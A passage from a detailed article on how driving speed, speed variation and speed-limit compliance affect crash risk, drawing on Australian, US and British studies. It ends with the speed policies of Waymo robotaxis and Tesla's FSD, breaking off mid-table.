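which grows with σ. Let risk double with every extra 5 km/h, and compare two roads with the same mean speed and standard deviations of 4 and 6 mph. The road with more varied speeds has 65% more crashes, because its fast drivers add more risk than its slow drivers remove. If k is negative, so that slower is always more dangerous, k² stays the same and the difference is again 65%. Someone who sees only the crash totals can't tell these two worlds apart, although in one of them a slow driver makes the road safer and in the other more dangerous.

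Pooling data from different roads can also hide a real effect of speed. Davis (2006), in *Aggregation Biases in Road Safety Research*, simulated pedestrians running into the road on 25 residential streets, using traffic measured on each street. On any one street, faster traffic meant more collisions. Across the 25 streets, mean speed had almost no relation to collisions, because the amount of traffic varied tenfold and this hid the effect of the smaller differences in speed. In another example, a strictly enforced 25 mph limit cuts the risk at each of two sites, but pooling their data makes the risk appear to double because more of the pedestrians happen to be at the more dangerous site after the change.

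Roads with more varied speeds seem to have more crashes. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, accepts that there is a link but considers it impossible to quantify because the studies and their methods differ too much to combine. *Safety performance metrics for decision making* found that, on arterials in Georgia, gaps between percentile speeds were more informative about crashes than any single percentile. It proposes measuring, among others, the gap between the median and the 85th percentile, which captures how far faster drivers exceed the typical speed. But *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes* (Kockelman and Ma, 2010) examined 30-second traffic readings from before crashes on Southern California freeways and found no evidence that either speed or its variation triggered them.

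### The case-control studies

A case-control study is a better way to find out whether slow drivers are at more risk. It compares the speeds of cars that crashed with the speeds of other cars at the same place. Medical researchers use the same design to look for the causes of disease.

Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997), in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, investigated 151 cars involved in crashes in Adelaide, Australia, where the speed limit was 60 km/h (37 mph). They went to the scene of each crash and reconstructed the car's speed before the crash by computer. For each of these cars, they used a laser gun to measure the speeds of four other cars travelling in the same direction at the same spot, time of day and day of the week. They left out cars that had slowed down to turn.

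The risk of a casualty crash, one in which somebody is hurt, doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. Nearly a quarter of the crashed cars were travelling faster than 72 km/h, compared with about 2% of free-flowing traffic. Cars below 60 km/h had no higher risk than cars at 60.

The team repeated the study on rural roads with limits of 80 km/h or more. *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement* (Kloeden, Ponte and McLean, 2001) reports that risk rose exponentially at high speeds in both studies, and that the team again found no extra risk for slow cars. Risk rose less steeply on the rural roads, doubling with about every additional 10 km/h according to *Speed facts*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport.

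The example road's limit is 72 km/h, which falls between the two kinds of road. If the Australian results apply there, a car at the mean speed of 48 mph has a 40% to 95% higher risk of a casualty crash than a car at the limit. At the 85th-percentile speed, the risk is three to eight times as high. According to the Global Road Safety Partnership's *Speed and accident risk* (2023), driving 10–20% above a road's average speed raises risk about as much as driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 or 0.08. On the example road, that range is 53 to 58 mph.

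Reconstructing a crash gives a better estimate of speed than asking the driver, but it still involves guesses about friction and braking. Some of the measured danger of fast driving may also come from the kind of people who drive fast, just as drunk drivers may explain some of the danger of slow driving. Among drivers aged 21 and over in fatal American crashes in 1995, 34% wore seat belts when speed was a factor and 62% when it wasn't, so people who speed seem to take other risks too. An automated vehicle traveling at 54 mph may therefore be less dangerous than the average human driver at that speed.

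A reanalysis of the Adelaide data, *Does The Crash Rate Really Double For Each 5 km/h* (2000), concludes instead that a U shape represents them best. With only 151 crashed cars, the estimates for slow drivers can't be very precise, so a modest extra risk at low speeds remains possible, but not a hundredfold risk like Solomon's.

Davis and colleagues looked at one type of crash at a time. They took ten serious or fatal crashes from the Adelaide data and ten fatal ones from Minnesota, all involving vehicles that ran off the road. For each crashed vehicle, they used a range of possible speeds instead of a single one, weighting each speed by how well it fitted the skid marks, damage or other evidence. They then tested whether a curve that could bend into a U fitted better than one that only rose with speed.

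The study is good evidence against a universal U-shaped curve relating speed to crash risk. In the Adelaide data, the term that would bend the curve into a U was close to zero. In the Minnesota data, the bottom of the fitted U was 10 or 11 mph below the average speed, and 97 of the 100 comparison vehicles were faster than that, so risk rose with speed over almost the whole range that people drove. However, twenty crashes is a small sample, and the study hardly tests Hauer's argument about overtaking, because traffic coming from behind a slow car matters least in run-off-road crashes.

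SWOV draws much the same conclusion from the research as a whole. Drivers who are faster than average have a higher risk, while those who are slower than average have neither a higher nor a lower risk. SWOV attributes the older results to manoeuvring cars. This would mean that an automated vehicle travelling faster than average should clearly benefit from slowing to the average speed, but the benefit of going slower still is less certain. The Adelaide results for speeds just above the limit are more favourable to the slower car, at least on roads where the limit is below the average speed.

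### What happens in the crash

People disagree about how speed affects the number of crashes, but there is no serious dispute that it makes them worse. For people inside a car, the most useful measure is the change in the car's speed during the impact. The Federal Highway Administration's review gives these figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away:

| Change in speed during impact | Occupants with a serious injury or worse |
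|---|---|
| 1–10 mph | 1% |
| 11–20 mph | 3% |
| 21–30 mph | 11% |
| 31–40 mph | 28% |
| 41–50 mph | 41% |
| Over 50 mph | 54% |

The risk of death rises even more steeply, roughly with the fourth power of the change in speed. According to the review, the risk at 50 mph is 15 times the risk at 25 mph.

Pedestrians have far less protection. The same review cites European figures from 1995 in which 5% of pedestrians died when a vehicle hit them at 20 mph, 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph. These figures are old, and cars and emergency medicine have changed, but the risk of death would still rise with speed after any plausible correction.

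A small difference in travelling speed can become a large difference in impact speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on the example road at a distance where a driver doing 45 mph can just stop. That distance is about 60 metres by the stopping-distance formula from the first section, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7 for a dry road. A driver doing 48 mph travels further before braking and hits the pedestrian at 20 mph. A driver doing 54 mph hits the pedestrian at 37 mph. In the European figures, the pedestrian's chance of dying is about one in 20 at the lower impact speed and well over half at the higher one.

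### When all the traffic slows down

Two formulas are in common use for predicting what happens to crashes when traffic as a whole speeds up or slows down. The older one is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, in which

new crashes / old crashes = (new mean speed / old mean speed)ⁿ

The exponent n is 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes together, and 2 for all injury crashes. If the mean speed on the example road falls from 48 to 45 mph, the formula predicts 23% fewer fatal crashes.

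The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik proposed an exponential model instead:

relative rate = exp(β × change in mean speed in km/h)

Here β is 0.08 for fatal outcomes, 0.06 for serious ones and 0.04 for slight ones. A fall of 3 mph is 4.83 km/h, so the model predicts that the fatal crash rate will fall to exp(−0.386), or 0.68, times its old value, a 32% reduction. It also predicts 25% fewer serious outcomes and 18% fewer slight ones.

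The models differ because the power model depends on the ratio of the new mean speed to the old, and Elvik's depends on the difference between them. For a small change in speed, the power model predicts that fatal crashes change by a fraction 4/v for each km/h, where v is the mean speed in km/h. Elvik's model predicts 8% for each km/h at any speed. The two agree at 50 km/h, and on faster roads Elvik's model predicts a larger benefit from slowing down.

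Both formulas describe what happens when the average speed of all traffic changes, so neither applies to a single car. One automated vehicle driving at 45 mph while everyone else stays at 48 does not get the 32% reduction. *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* attributes the confusing variety of results in this field largely to such differences in definition, since "speed" may mean one car's speed, the local average or the posted limit.

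### One car at the limit on a faster freeway

The hardest case for a vehicle that obeys the limit is a freeway where other drivers exceed it. Suppose the limit is 60 mph, other traffic averages 70 mph with a standard deviation of 6, and 1,500 vehicles an hour travel in that direction. By Hauer's formula, a car at 60 mph has about 3.5 overtakings per mile, or one every 17 seconds. A car at 70 mph has about 1.5 per mile, so keeping to the limit results in about 2.4 times as many overtakings.

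How much extra risk that brings is uncertain, but the evidence limits how large it could be. Even on Solomon's curve, errors included, vehicles about 10 mph below the average speed had only around 1.8 times the crash rate of those near it. In the Indiana study, a difference of 10 mph hardly mattered once turning vehicles were excluded. Most of the alarming results come from much larger differences. In about a third of Solomon's two-car rear-end collisions, the cars' speeds differed by more than 30 mph, compared with less than 1% of pairs in normal traffic.

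A collision caused only by a 10 mph difference in speed would also tend to be mild. If a car at 70 mph runs into the back of an equally heavy car at 60, each changes speed by about 5 mph, which is in the lowest band of the injury table. But a heavy truck at 70 would change the slower car's speed by nearly 10 mph. Either driver might also lose control and hit something else.

Whether the slower car has fewer crashes depends on how common same-direction crashes are. Suppose these increase in proportion to overtakings, and other crashes halve with every 10 km/h reduction in speed, as on the Australian rural roads. Driving at 60 mph instead of 70 mph then multiplies same-direction crashes by 2.4 and cuts the rest by two thirds. The slower car has fewer crashes overall if same-direction crashes make up less than about a third of the total for a car at 70 mph. They made up 5% of fatal crashes on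 all American roads in 1996, but the share on freeways is probably much higher, because freeways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians. The case for the slower car is stronger for deaths than for minor crashes, and the calculation relies on rates from a different kind of road.

In a simulation of heavy freeway traffic, slow driving increased predicted risk more than speeding did. *The impact of vehicle moving violations and freeway traffic flow* counted the stretches of a simulated freeway that its model classed as high-risk. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, there were 34 when nobody broke the rules, 41 with the higher of two levels of speeding and 107 with the higher level of slow driving. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the lower level of slow driving made almost no difference. The simulation suggests that a slow vehicle adds more risk in heavy traffic, where drivers behind it have less room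 to change lanes. But these counts are predictions of risk rather than records of crashes, and they don't measure how badly people would be hurt.

The real-world studies all observed human drivers, some of whom were slow because they were drunk, lost or about to turn, so the studies can't isolate the effect of an automated car holding a steady 60 mph in the right-hand lane. They also mostly count the vehicles that crash, and a slow vehicle can cause a crash without being in it. One of the Minnesota cases began when a slower vehicle merged into the driver's lane. If someone brakes hard behind an automated car and a third vehicle hits them, the automated car may drive on untouched, and its own record won't include the crash.

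## What happens to crashes when limits change or more drivers obey them?

The case-control studies in the previous section suggest that a driver who slows down is safer. They can't show whether a city would get that benefit by lowering the speed limit, or a car maker by building cars that obey it. To find out, researchers compare crashes before and after a change, and preferably also track crashes in a similar place where nothing changed.

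If one of these studies finds a much larger fall in crashes than Elvik's exponential model predicts, something other than speed probably changed too.

### Higher limits in the United States

Congress set a national maximum of 55 mph in 1974, during the oil embargo, relaxed it for rural interstates in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. States then raised their limits at different times and by different amounts, so researchers could compare them. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, did this for 1993 to 2017 on behalf of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Farmer modelled each state's deaths per mile driven, λ, as

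log λ = α + β₁·(years since 1992) + β₂·(maximum limit, in steps of 5 mph) + β₃·(other factors)

The other factors were unemployment, the share of young people and seat belt use. For interstates and freeways, β₂ was 0.0813, so each 5 mph increase in the speed limit was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate (exp(0.0813) ≈ 1.085; 95% confidence interval 5.5% to 11.5%). On other roads, the death rate was 2.8% higher per 5 mph. Over the 25 years, Farmer attributes 36,760 deaths to higher limits, about 4% of all road deaths.

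The freeway result is more convincing than the total. Farmer used each state's highest speed limit, which is normally on a freeway, yet almost two thirds of the 36,760 deaths were on other roads. Drivers may keep driving faster after they leave the freeway. But states that raised their limits may also have differed in ways the model left out, such as road improvements and driving laws. In 1994 Lave and Elias argued that higher interstate limits saved lives overall by freeing police to patrol more dangerous roads. Farmer instead attributed additional deaths on other roads to higher limits.

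Farmer did not measure speeds, but in Elvik's model an 8.5% rise in deaths corresponds to a rise of roughly 0.6 mph in mean speed. If drivers had sped up by the full 5 mph, the model would predict 90% more deaths. So either drivers responded weakly to the higher maximum, or it applied to only a small part of each state's freeways.

Drivers on some roads responded much more strongly. After Texas raised the limit on three urban freeways from 55 to 70 mph, the share of cars travelling faster than 70 rose from 15% to about 50% within a year, according to *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025). IIHS's *Lower speed limits* (2026) reports 14% more fatal and injury crashes on Texas freeways where the limit rose from 70 to 75. It also reports that when the limit on a Utah interstate rose from 75 to 80, average speeds increased but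 the variation in speed did not decline, which is evidence against the idea that a higher limit brings drivers' speeds closer together.

### Lower limits in American cities

Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in January 2017. IIHS researchers compared drivers there with drivers in Providence, Rhode Island, which kept its old limit. The odds that a Boston driver exceeded the limit fell by only 3%, but the odds of exceeding it by more than 10 mph fell by 29%. Average speeds hardly changed. The researchers measured speeds rather than injuries, so they didn't show that the lower limit made the roads safer, but it plausibly did if the fastest drivers cause a large share of the harm.

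Seattle lowered its default limits by 5 mph in November 2016, and IIHS studied the effect on injuries. Compared with nearby cities, the odds of an injury crash fell by 17% downtown and by 7% elsewhere in Seattle, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. For crashes with fatal, serious or evident injuries on the city's arterials, IIHS gives a reduction of 11% to 20%. Neither summary reports how much drivers slowed down, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from lower speeds.

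New York City cut the limit on unsigned streets from 30 to 25 mph in 2014, and researchers found 39% fewer injuries than on streets where the limit stayed the same. That effect looks too large to come from the lower limit alone. Using Elvik's figure for slight injuries, it would require mean speed to fall by almost 8 mph, although the limit fell by only 5. New York was also pursuing Vision Zero, a policy of eliminating road deaths, so other measures may have produced some of the reduction in injuries.

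### Twenty miles an hour in Britain

British councils have lowered limits from 30 to 20 mph on many streets, often by changing only the signs. According to IIHS, a 2025 review by Quddus and colleagues found that crashes fell by 26% on average, and by 22% where councils changed only the signs.

Three of the same researchers had found almost identical figures in an earlier analysis of 24 studies, which forms part of *LUSTRE* (Webster, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a report from a British transport safety council. Signs alone cut mean speed by about 1.8 mph, while schemes with speed humps or other physical measures cut it by 5.6 mph. With signs alone, the estimate is 7% fewer collisions causing death or serious injury, but the confidence interval runs from 36% fewer to 22% more, so the evidence is too weak to show whether these collisions rise or fall.

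Most of the 24 studies were weak. Few had a comparison group, and few allowed for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad record to improve by itself. Suppose every street in a town averages two crashes in three years, and the council puts up 20 mph signs on the streets that happened to have four or more in the last three. Crashes on those streets will fall from an average of 4.5 to two over the next three years, a 56% reduction, even if every driver ignores the signs.

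A comparison group removes some of these errors. ETSC's *20mph limits in London linked to sharp fall in road injuries* reports that collisions fell by 35% on London streets with new 20 mph limits and by 12% in the control group. Collisions on the 20 mph streets were therefore about 26% lower than if they had followed the control group's trend (0.65/0.88 = 0.74).

Belfast had a less encouraging result. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* compared streets with the city's new limits to control sites over three years. Mean speed changed by 0.2 mph after one year and 0.8 mph after three, and there was no statistically significant difference in collisions between the streets and the control sites. As with the raised American limits in the first section, the new signs barely changed how fast people drove, so we wouldn't expect them to have prevented many crashes.

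### The Welsh experiment

Wales made 20 mph the default limit on residential and other built-up streets on 17 September 2023. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km. Because the change covered nearly all such streets at once, regression to the mean is much less of a problem than in a scheme that targets a few streets with bad crash records.

MotorEasy's *Is the 20mph Limit the Answer to Safer Roads?* quotes Transport for Wales measurements at nine locations, where the average speed fell from 28.9 to 24.8 mph, still above the 20 mph limit.

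Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh parliament's research service, compares casualties in mid-2023 and at the end of 2024, using four-quarter averages. It combines 20 and 30 mph roads because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads. Casualties on these roads fell by 23.8% in Wales and 5.2% in England, but rose by 3.1% in Scotland. Casualties on other Welsh roads rose by 4.4%. These comparisons make it hard to attribute the Welsh fall to a general trend.

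The newest figures look even better. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports 378 casualties on these roads from April to June 2026, against 584 in the same months of 2023. Collisions fell by 37%, from 477 to 299. But the limit probably didn't cause all of this. Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* puts the fall in collisions over the last year alone at 22% on 20 and 30 mph roads and 19% on all roads. A limit that took effect in 2023 is unlikely to have caused a sudden improvement across the whole network in 2026. The 37% and 22% falls together imply that collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads had already fallen by about 20% by spring 2025, which is the safer figure to credit to the policy. Some of the recent improvement may also come from how injuries were recorded, because *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes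 on record* (Peters, 2026) reports that statisticians have queried injury records from South Wales Police.

People in cars seem to have benefited a good deal. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers after Wales’s 20mph* (2026) reports around 400 fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. Before the change, these roads had about 2,300 casualties of all kinds a year.

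Opponents of Wales's 20 mph limit cite totals that include roads where the limit never changed. The party Reform wants to scrap it after 1,361 people died or were seriously injured on Welsh roads in 2025, according to *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026). *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* (Price, 2026) reports that deaths rose by seven that year to 91, but chance alone can easily make two yearly counts of that size differ by 13. In 2023, one Welsh police force also adopted a recording system that classifies more injuries as serious. After adjusting for this, Senedd Research finds 17.4% fewer deaths and serious injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads and 7.4% more on faster ones.

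The table compares the British results with Elvik's model, using the coefficient for slight injuries because most casualties are slight.

| Change | Fall in mean speed | Predicted fall in casualties | Reported fall in casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 20 mph schemes, signs only | 1.8 mph | 11% | 11% |
| Wales, to the end of 2024 | 4.1 mph | 23% | 24% |
| UK 20 mph schemes with physical measures | 5.6 mph | 30% | 40% |

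The agreement is closer than would be expected from studies of this quality, and some of it is probably luck. For serious injuries in Wales, the model predicts a fall of a third, about twice what the adjusted records show. Still, casualties fell most where drivers slowed down most. Where signs alone were used, collisions fell 22%, about double what a drop of 1.8 mph should produce, so the 11% fall in casualties is more believable.

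### Making drivers obey the limit they have

When a speed limit changes, the effect on crashes depends on both the new limit and how many drivers obey it. Studies of speed cameras come closer to isolating the effect of compliance. A 2010 review by Wilson and colleagues, summarised by Campolettano and colleagues, found that cameras reduced the number of speeding vehicles by 14% to 65%, average speeds by 1% to 15%, and fatal and serious injury crashes by 11% to 44%.

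Nilsson's power model predicts falls of 3% to 39% from those changes in average speed. The reported falls are a little larger, perhaps because authorities put cameras where there have recently been bad crashes, and those places tend to improve anyway. Cameras may also slow the fastest drivers most, which doesn't show up in the average speed.

Intelligent speed assistance is an in-car system that identifies the local speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car's speed down. The European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in new cars generally since July 2024. Webster and colleagues expect advisory systems to slow traffic less than mandatory limiters would and to take many years to spread through the fleet. In an American survey, more than 60% of drivers found a warning acceptable, and about half supported a limiter that would stop them from speeding. Drivers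 who get only a warning still choose their own speed, so a good safety record for cars with advisory systems wouldn't establish what happens when software chooses the speed.

### If everyone in two cities obeyed

Campolettano, Kusano and Victor estimated how full compliance with speed limits would affect crashes on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. All three work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in both cities and designs them to follow speed limits, so their employer has an interest in the result. They used a model because nobody has observed a city where every driver obeys the limit.

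The data came from the sensors on Waymo's cars over two dry weekdays in September 2024. The human sample included only oncoming vehicles within 30 metres on straight road, because drivers behind a Waymo car might slow down in response to it. This gave about 455,000 observations, each an average speed over one stretch of road between intersections. The data for the compliant fleet were 1.6 million observations of Waymo's own cars on the same streets.

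Depending on the road, 33% to 49% of human drivers were speeding, and 10% to 23% were more than 5 mph over the limit. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) reports that 27% to 47% were speeding in an earlier sample. Both ranges are below the 59% that De Leonardis and colleagues found on major arterials nationwide. One reason may be that the Waymo researchers included some traffic that signals or other cars had slowed. On a 45 mph road, they counted a stretch as free-flowing if oncoming traffic averaged more than 30 mph.

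Their calculation uses a version of Elvik's model that divides drivers into bands by speed. On San Francisco's 30 mph roads, humans averaged 28.1 mph with a standard deviation of 6. Each band is half a standard deviation wide, or 3 mph. For a band with average speed u, the relative risk of a fatal crash is

exp(0.08 × (u − 28.1 mph, converted to km/h))

A driver in the 38.7 mph band is about 17 km/h above the mean, so the driver's relative risk is exp(1.36), or 3.9. Multiplying this by the 3.6% of drivers in the band gives the band's contribution to deaths, 0.141. The researchers repeat this for every band, then redo the calculation using the Waymo cars' shares instead of the human drivers' shares.

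| Average speed in band | Human drivers | Waymo cars | Relative fatal risk | Human contribution | Waymo contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.8 mph | 0.9% | 0% | 8.51 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 41.7 mph | 1.5% | 0% | 5.76 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 38.7 mph | 3.6% | 0% | 3.91 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 35.7 mph | 7.6% | 0% | 2.65 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 32.7 mph | 13.3% | 0% | 1.79 | 0.239 | 0 |
| 29.6 mph | 19.3% | 34.9% | 1.22 | 0.234 | 0.425 |
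| 26.6 mph | 20.8% | 32.4% | 0.82 | 0.171 | 0.266 |
| 23.6 mph | 17.3% | 20.6% | 0.56 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| 20.6 mph | 10.6% | 12.1% | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Below 19 mph | 5.2% | 0% | 0.12–0.26 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.291 | 0.852 |

The model predicts 34% fewer deaths. The five fastest bands contain 27% of the human drivers but account for 57% of the modelled deaths.

Across all the roads in the study, the predicted reduction in deaths ranges from 27% to 43%. Based on the average number of deaths in 2021 and 2022, 82 lives would be saved each year, 75 in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco, or 30% of the deaths on these roads. The study leaves out roads with limits of 40 mph or of 50 mph and above, where about half of the two areas' fatal crashes happened.

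More than half of the 82 lives come from Phoenix roads with a 45 mph limit, like the example road. On those roads, the Waymo cars were no slower on average than human drivers (42.1 mph versus 41.9 mph). Their speeds varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.0 mph versus 7.3 mph, and hardly any of the cars were in the fast bands. If the model is right, a city could save many lives on such roads without making the average trip longer.

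Waymo's cars may not be a good stand-in for law-abiding people, since they differ from human drivers in more than their compliance. But if every driver in the five fastest bands slowed to exactly 30 mph and nobody else changed, the same calculation would still give 31% fewer deaths in the San Francisco example. Campolettano and colleagues also cite Vadeby's estimate that Sweden would save 51 lives a year, or 20% of its road deaths, if speeding drivers slowed to the limit and everyone else drove as before. Vadeby calculated this from the change in mean speed alone.

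The risk assigned to the fastest drivers is more doubtful. The coefficient of 0.08 comes from changes in the mean speed of whole roads, but the model applies it to groups of drivers on one road. The Adelaide study found a steeper rise in risk for individual cars, which would make the benefit of compliance larger. But some people who drive at 45 in a 30 zone are drunk or reckless and would still be so at 30, which would make the benefit smaller. As a rough comparison, police records list speeding as a factor in 28% of fatal crashes in the Phoenix area and 36% in San Francisco, so a 30% reduction would mean preventing about as many deaths as occur in all speeding-related crashes. Some of those crashes would surely have killed someone even at the limit. The estimate of 82 is therefore plausible but probably somewhat high for these roads, unless slowing down also prevents many deaths that police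 don't attribute to speed.

### A few compliant cars among many

These estimates assume that everyone complies. In the model each vehicle's contribution is separate, so if 5% of drivers switched to compliant vehicles and nobody else changed, that would save about 5% of the 82 lives, or four a year. The number could be larger if compliant cars slow the traffic behind them.

A Swedish team, Nygårdhs and colleagues, simulated something similar with geofencing, in which software limits a vehicle's speed inside a mapped area. According to Campolettano and colleagues, the team found a statistically significant fall in the 85th-percentile speed when only 10% of vehicles had the limiter. More than 70% of vehicles had to have it before that speed came close to the limit, and the share required was higher on slower roads.

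A fall in the 85th-percentile speed doesn't by itself show that compliant vehicles slowed other drivers down. Suppose a share of the vehicles on the example road travels at exactly 45 mph and the rest drive as before. With a share of 10%, the 85th-percentile speed falls from 54.2 to 53.8 mph because fewer vehicles are fast. It reaches 45 mph when the share is 78%.

Whether faster drivers slow down behind a compliant car depends mostly on whether they have room to pass. By Hauer's formula, with 600 vehicles an hour in one direction, roughly one faster driver per mile catches up with a car doing 45 mph on the example road. If there is a second lane, that driver will probably overtake, which carries the small risk that worried Hauer. If there is only one lane and no gap in oncoming traffic, that driver and everyone who catches up later have to slow to 45. The compliant car then acts as a pacer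 and makes the whole queue obey the limit. An impatient driver might still follow too closely or overtake where it isn't safe, but a model based only on speeds would count the queue as an improvement.

Waymo's cars already detect the speeds of vehicles all around them. The company could measure pacing by comparing the speeds of drivers travelling in the same direction as its cars with those of oncoming drivers on the same street, and by counting how often drivers overtake its cars. The 2025 study used only oncoming drivers because the others might have been reacting to the Waymo car.

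## What speeds do today's automated vehicles choose?

Waymo chose to have its cars keep to the speed limit. But in 2014, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, its lead software engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, told Reuters that the cars could go up to 10 mph over the limit when traffic called for it. His reason was that keeping to the limit can be dangerous when other cars are going much faster, a belief that goes back to Solomon's curve.

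By the end of 2015, Google instead wanted its cars to go at the speed limit and rejected claims that this made them unsafe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* Critics could point to a University of Michigan study, which found that self-driving cars from Google, Delphi and Audi crashed about twice as often as ordinary cars, although the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the crashes.

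The newspaper blamed the crash rate on the cars' strict rule-following, but the study is weak evidence for that. The cars had covered only 1.2 million miles, and Brandon Schoettle, one of the researchers, thought they reacted faster than the drivers behind them expected, which is a problem with sudden braking rather than with obeying the speed limit.

A developer that promises to obey the speed limit still has to choose a speed at or below it. In November 2015 a police officer in California pulled over a driverless car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Raj Rajkumar, who directed a self-driving car laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, said that when a car drives at the limit on highways, "pretty much everybody on the road is just zipping past you". He still expected companies to obey the limit for the time being.

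### Waymo on city streets

Waymo has kept Google's later policy. The company says its cars also account for temporary limits in places such as school and construction zones.

The best evidence that Waymo's cars obey the limit is the company's own sensor data, described in the previous section. The speeds in that data are averages over stretches of road, so a car could exceed the limit for a few seconds without affecting the result. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* reports that Waymo's policy allows the cars to go slightly over the limit, for example to change lanes, and that they go below it in construction areas.

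A compliance figure also depends on where the researchers got the speed limits. In its 2023 study of human speeding, Waymo took each road's posted limit from its own map. If that map listed 35 mph for a street where the sign shows 25, a Waymo car doing 35 there would be speeding, but anyone who checked its speed against the map instead of the sign would count it as compliant.

### Waymo on freeways

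Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), did not mention speed, but the company told reporters its policy. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*, the cars travel up to the posted limit, which is 65 mph on some of these roads, and may exceed it "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances". eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* gives a longer version of the statement, which puts the margin at "a few miles over the limit".

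The statement doesn't define an extraordinary circumstance. Lane changes are routine, so the freeway exception may be narrower than the one Sherwood News describes, or the company may have described one policy in two ways. An exception could help by shortening the time a car spends beside a truck. If the car has to gain 60 metres to get past a truck doing 60 mph, this takes 27 seconds at 65 mph and 17 seconds at 68 mph. But a driver could make the same argument every time a truck is in the way, and then the exception would be an ordinary speed offset.

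*Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, describes the cars as designed to keep up with traffic while travelling up to the speed limit. They can't do both on a freeway where most drivers are speeding. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, points out that they may travel well below the speed of other traffic, as does the car in the third section, which drives at 60 mph among others averaging 70.

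Little is public about the speeds the cars have actually reached. A San Francisco Chronicle reporter who rode in one before the launch saw it reach 65 mph, according to GovTech's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports*. That speed is consistent with the policy, but it comes from a single ride.

Passengers lose little time when the car obeys the limit. In a 2023 race that Lee describes, a Tesla took the freeway across Phoenix and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes. A Waymo car, which had to avoid freeways at the time, took nearly 55. If the whole 21 miles had been on a clear freeway, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 would have saved less than three minutes. So a robotaxi saves far more time by using the freeway than by speeding on it. One rider in FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* still wished the car could exceed the limit, and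 graded the trip a B-plus. According to the same report, Waymo's policy could change as the technology develops.

Waymo's passengers currently can't use freeways. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three cars had entered a closed construction area on US 101, a problem that had already led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June (The Washington Times, 2026). Another car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back all the traffic behind them.

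Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV did not complain that the cars exceeded posted limits. In a traffic break, cars should match the police car's speed, however high the posted limit is. Obeying signs doesn't help much if the software fails to recognise that something else now sets the speed.

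Other robotaxi companies have published less about their speed policies. Neither Amazon's Zoox nor China's Baidu seems to have published a policy on speed limits like Waymo's. As of November 2025, Lee knew of no freeway service from Zoox. The Chinese company WeRide was offering some highway rides in Abu Dhabi with safety drivers, according to Insurance Journal.

### Tesla's profiles and speed offset

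Tesla has given more detail, mostly about the driver assistance system it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from March, FSD's speed depends on the driver's chosen profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. The five profiles, from slowest to fastest, are Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. More assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Sloth also chooses lanes more cautiously than Chill, and Mad Max changes lanes more often than Hurry.

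The notes don't give that maximum in miles per hour for any profile or explain how the software weighs the speed limit against traffic. They warn that FSD's speed may differ from the limit and that the driver is always responsible for the car's speed.

The speed offset is easier to describe exactly. Sherwood News quotes the owner's manual for the Model Y, in which the driver sets a percentage by which FSD may exceed the detected limit if that is necessary "to match the flow of traffic". If D is the detected limit and p is the offset, the maximum speed is

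(1 + p) × D

The maximum on the 45 mph example road is 49.5 mph with a 10% offset and 54 mph with a 20% offset, which is almost exactly the 85th-percentile speed there. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" that Tesla lets FSD exceed the limit at all, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026).

The table compares these policies on the example road and on the freeway from the third section. It assumes that each car matches the average speed of traffic until it reaches its maximum, and that the Tesla's profile does not change the result. Speeds are in mph.

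| Policy | Example road (limit 45, traffic 48) | Freeway (limit 60, traffic 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Google in 2014, up to 10 mph over | 48 | 70 |
| Waymo, without its exception | 45 | 60 |
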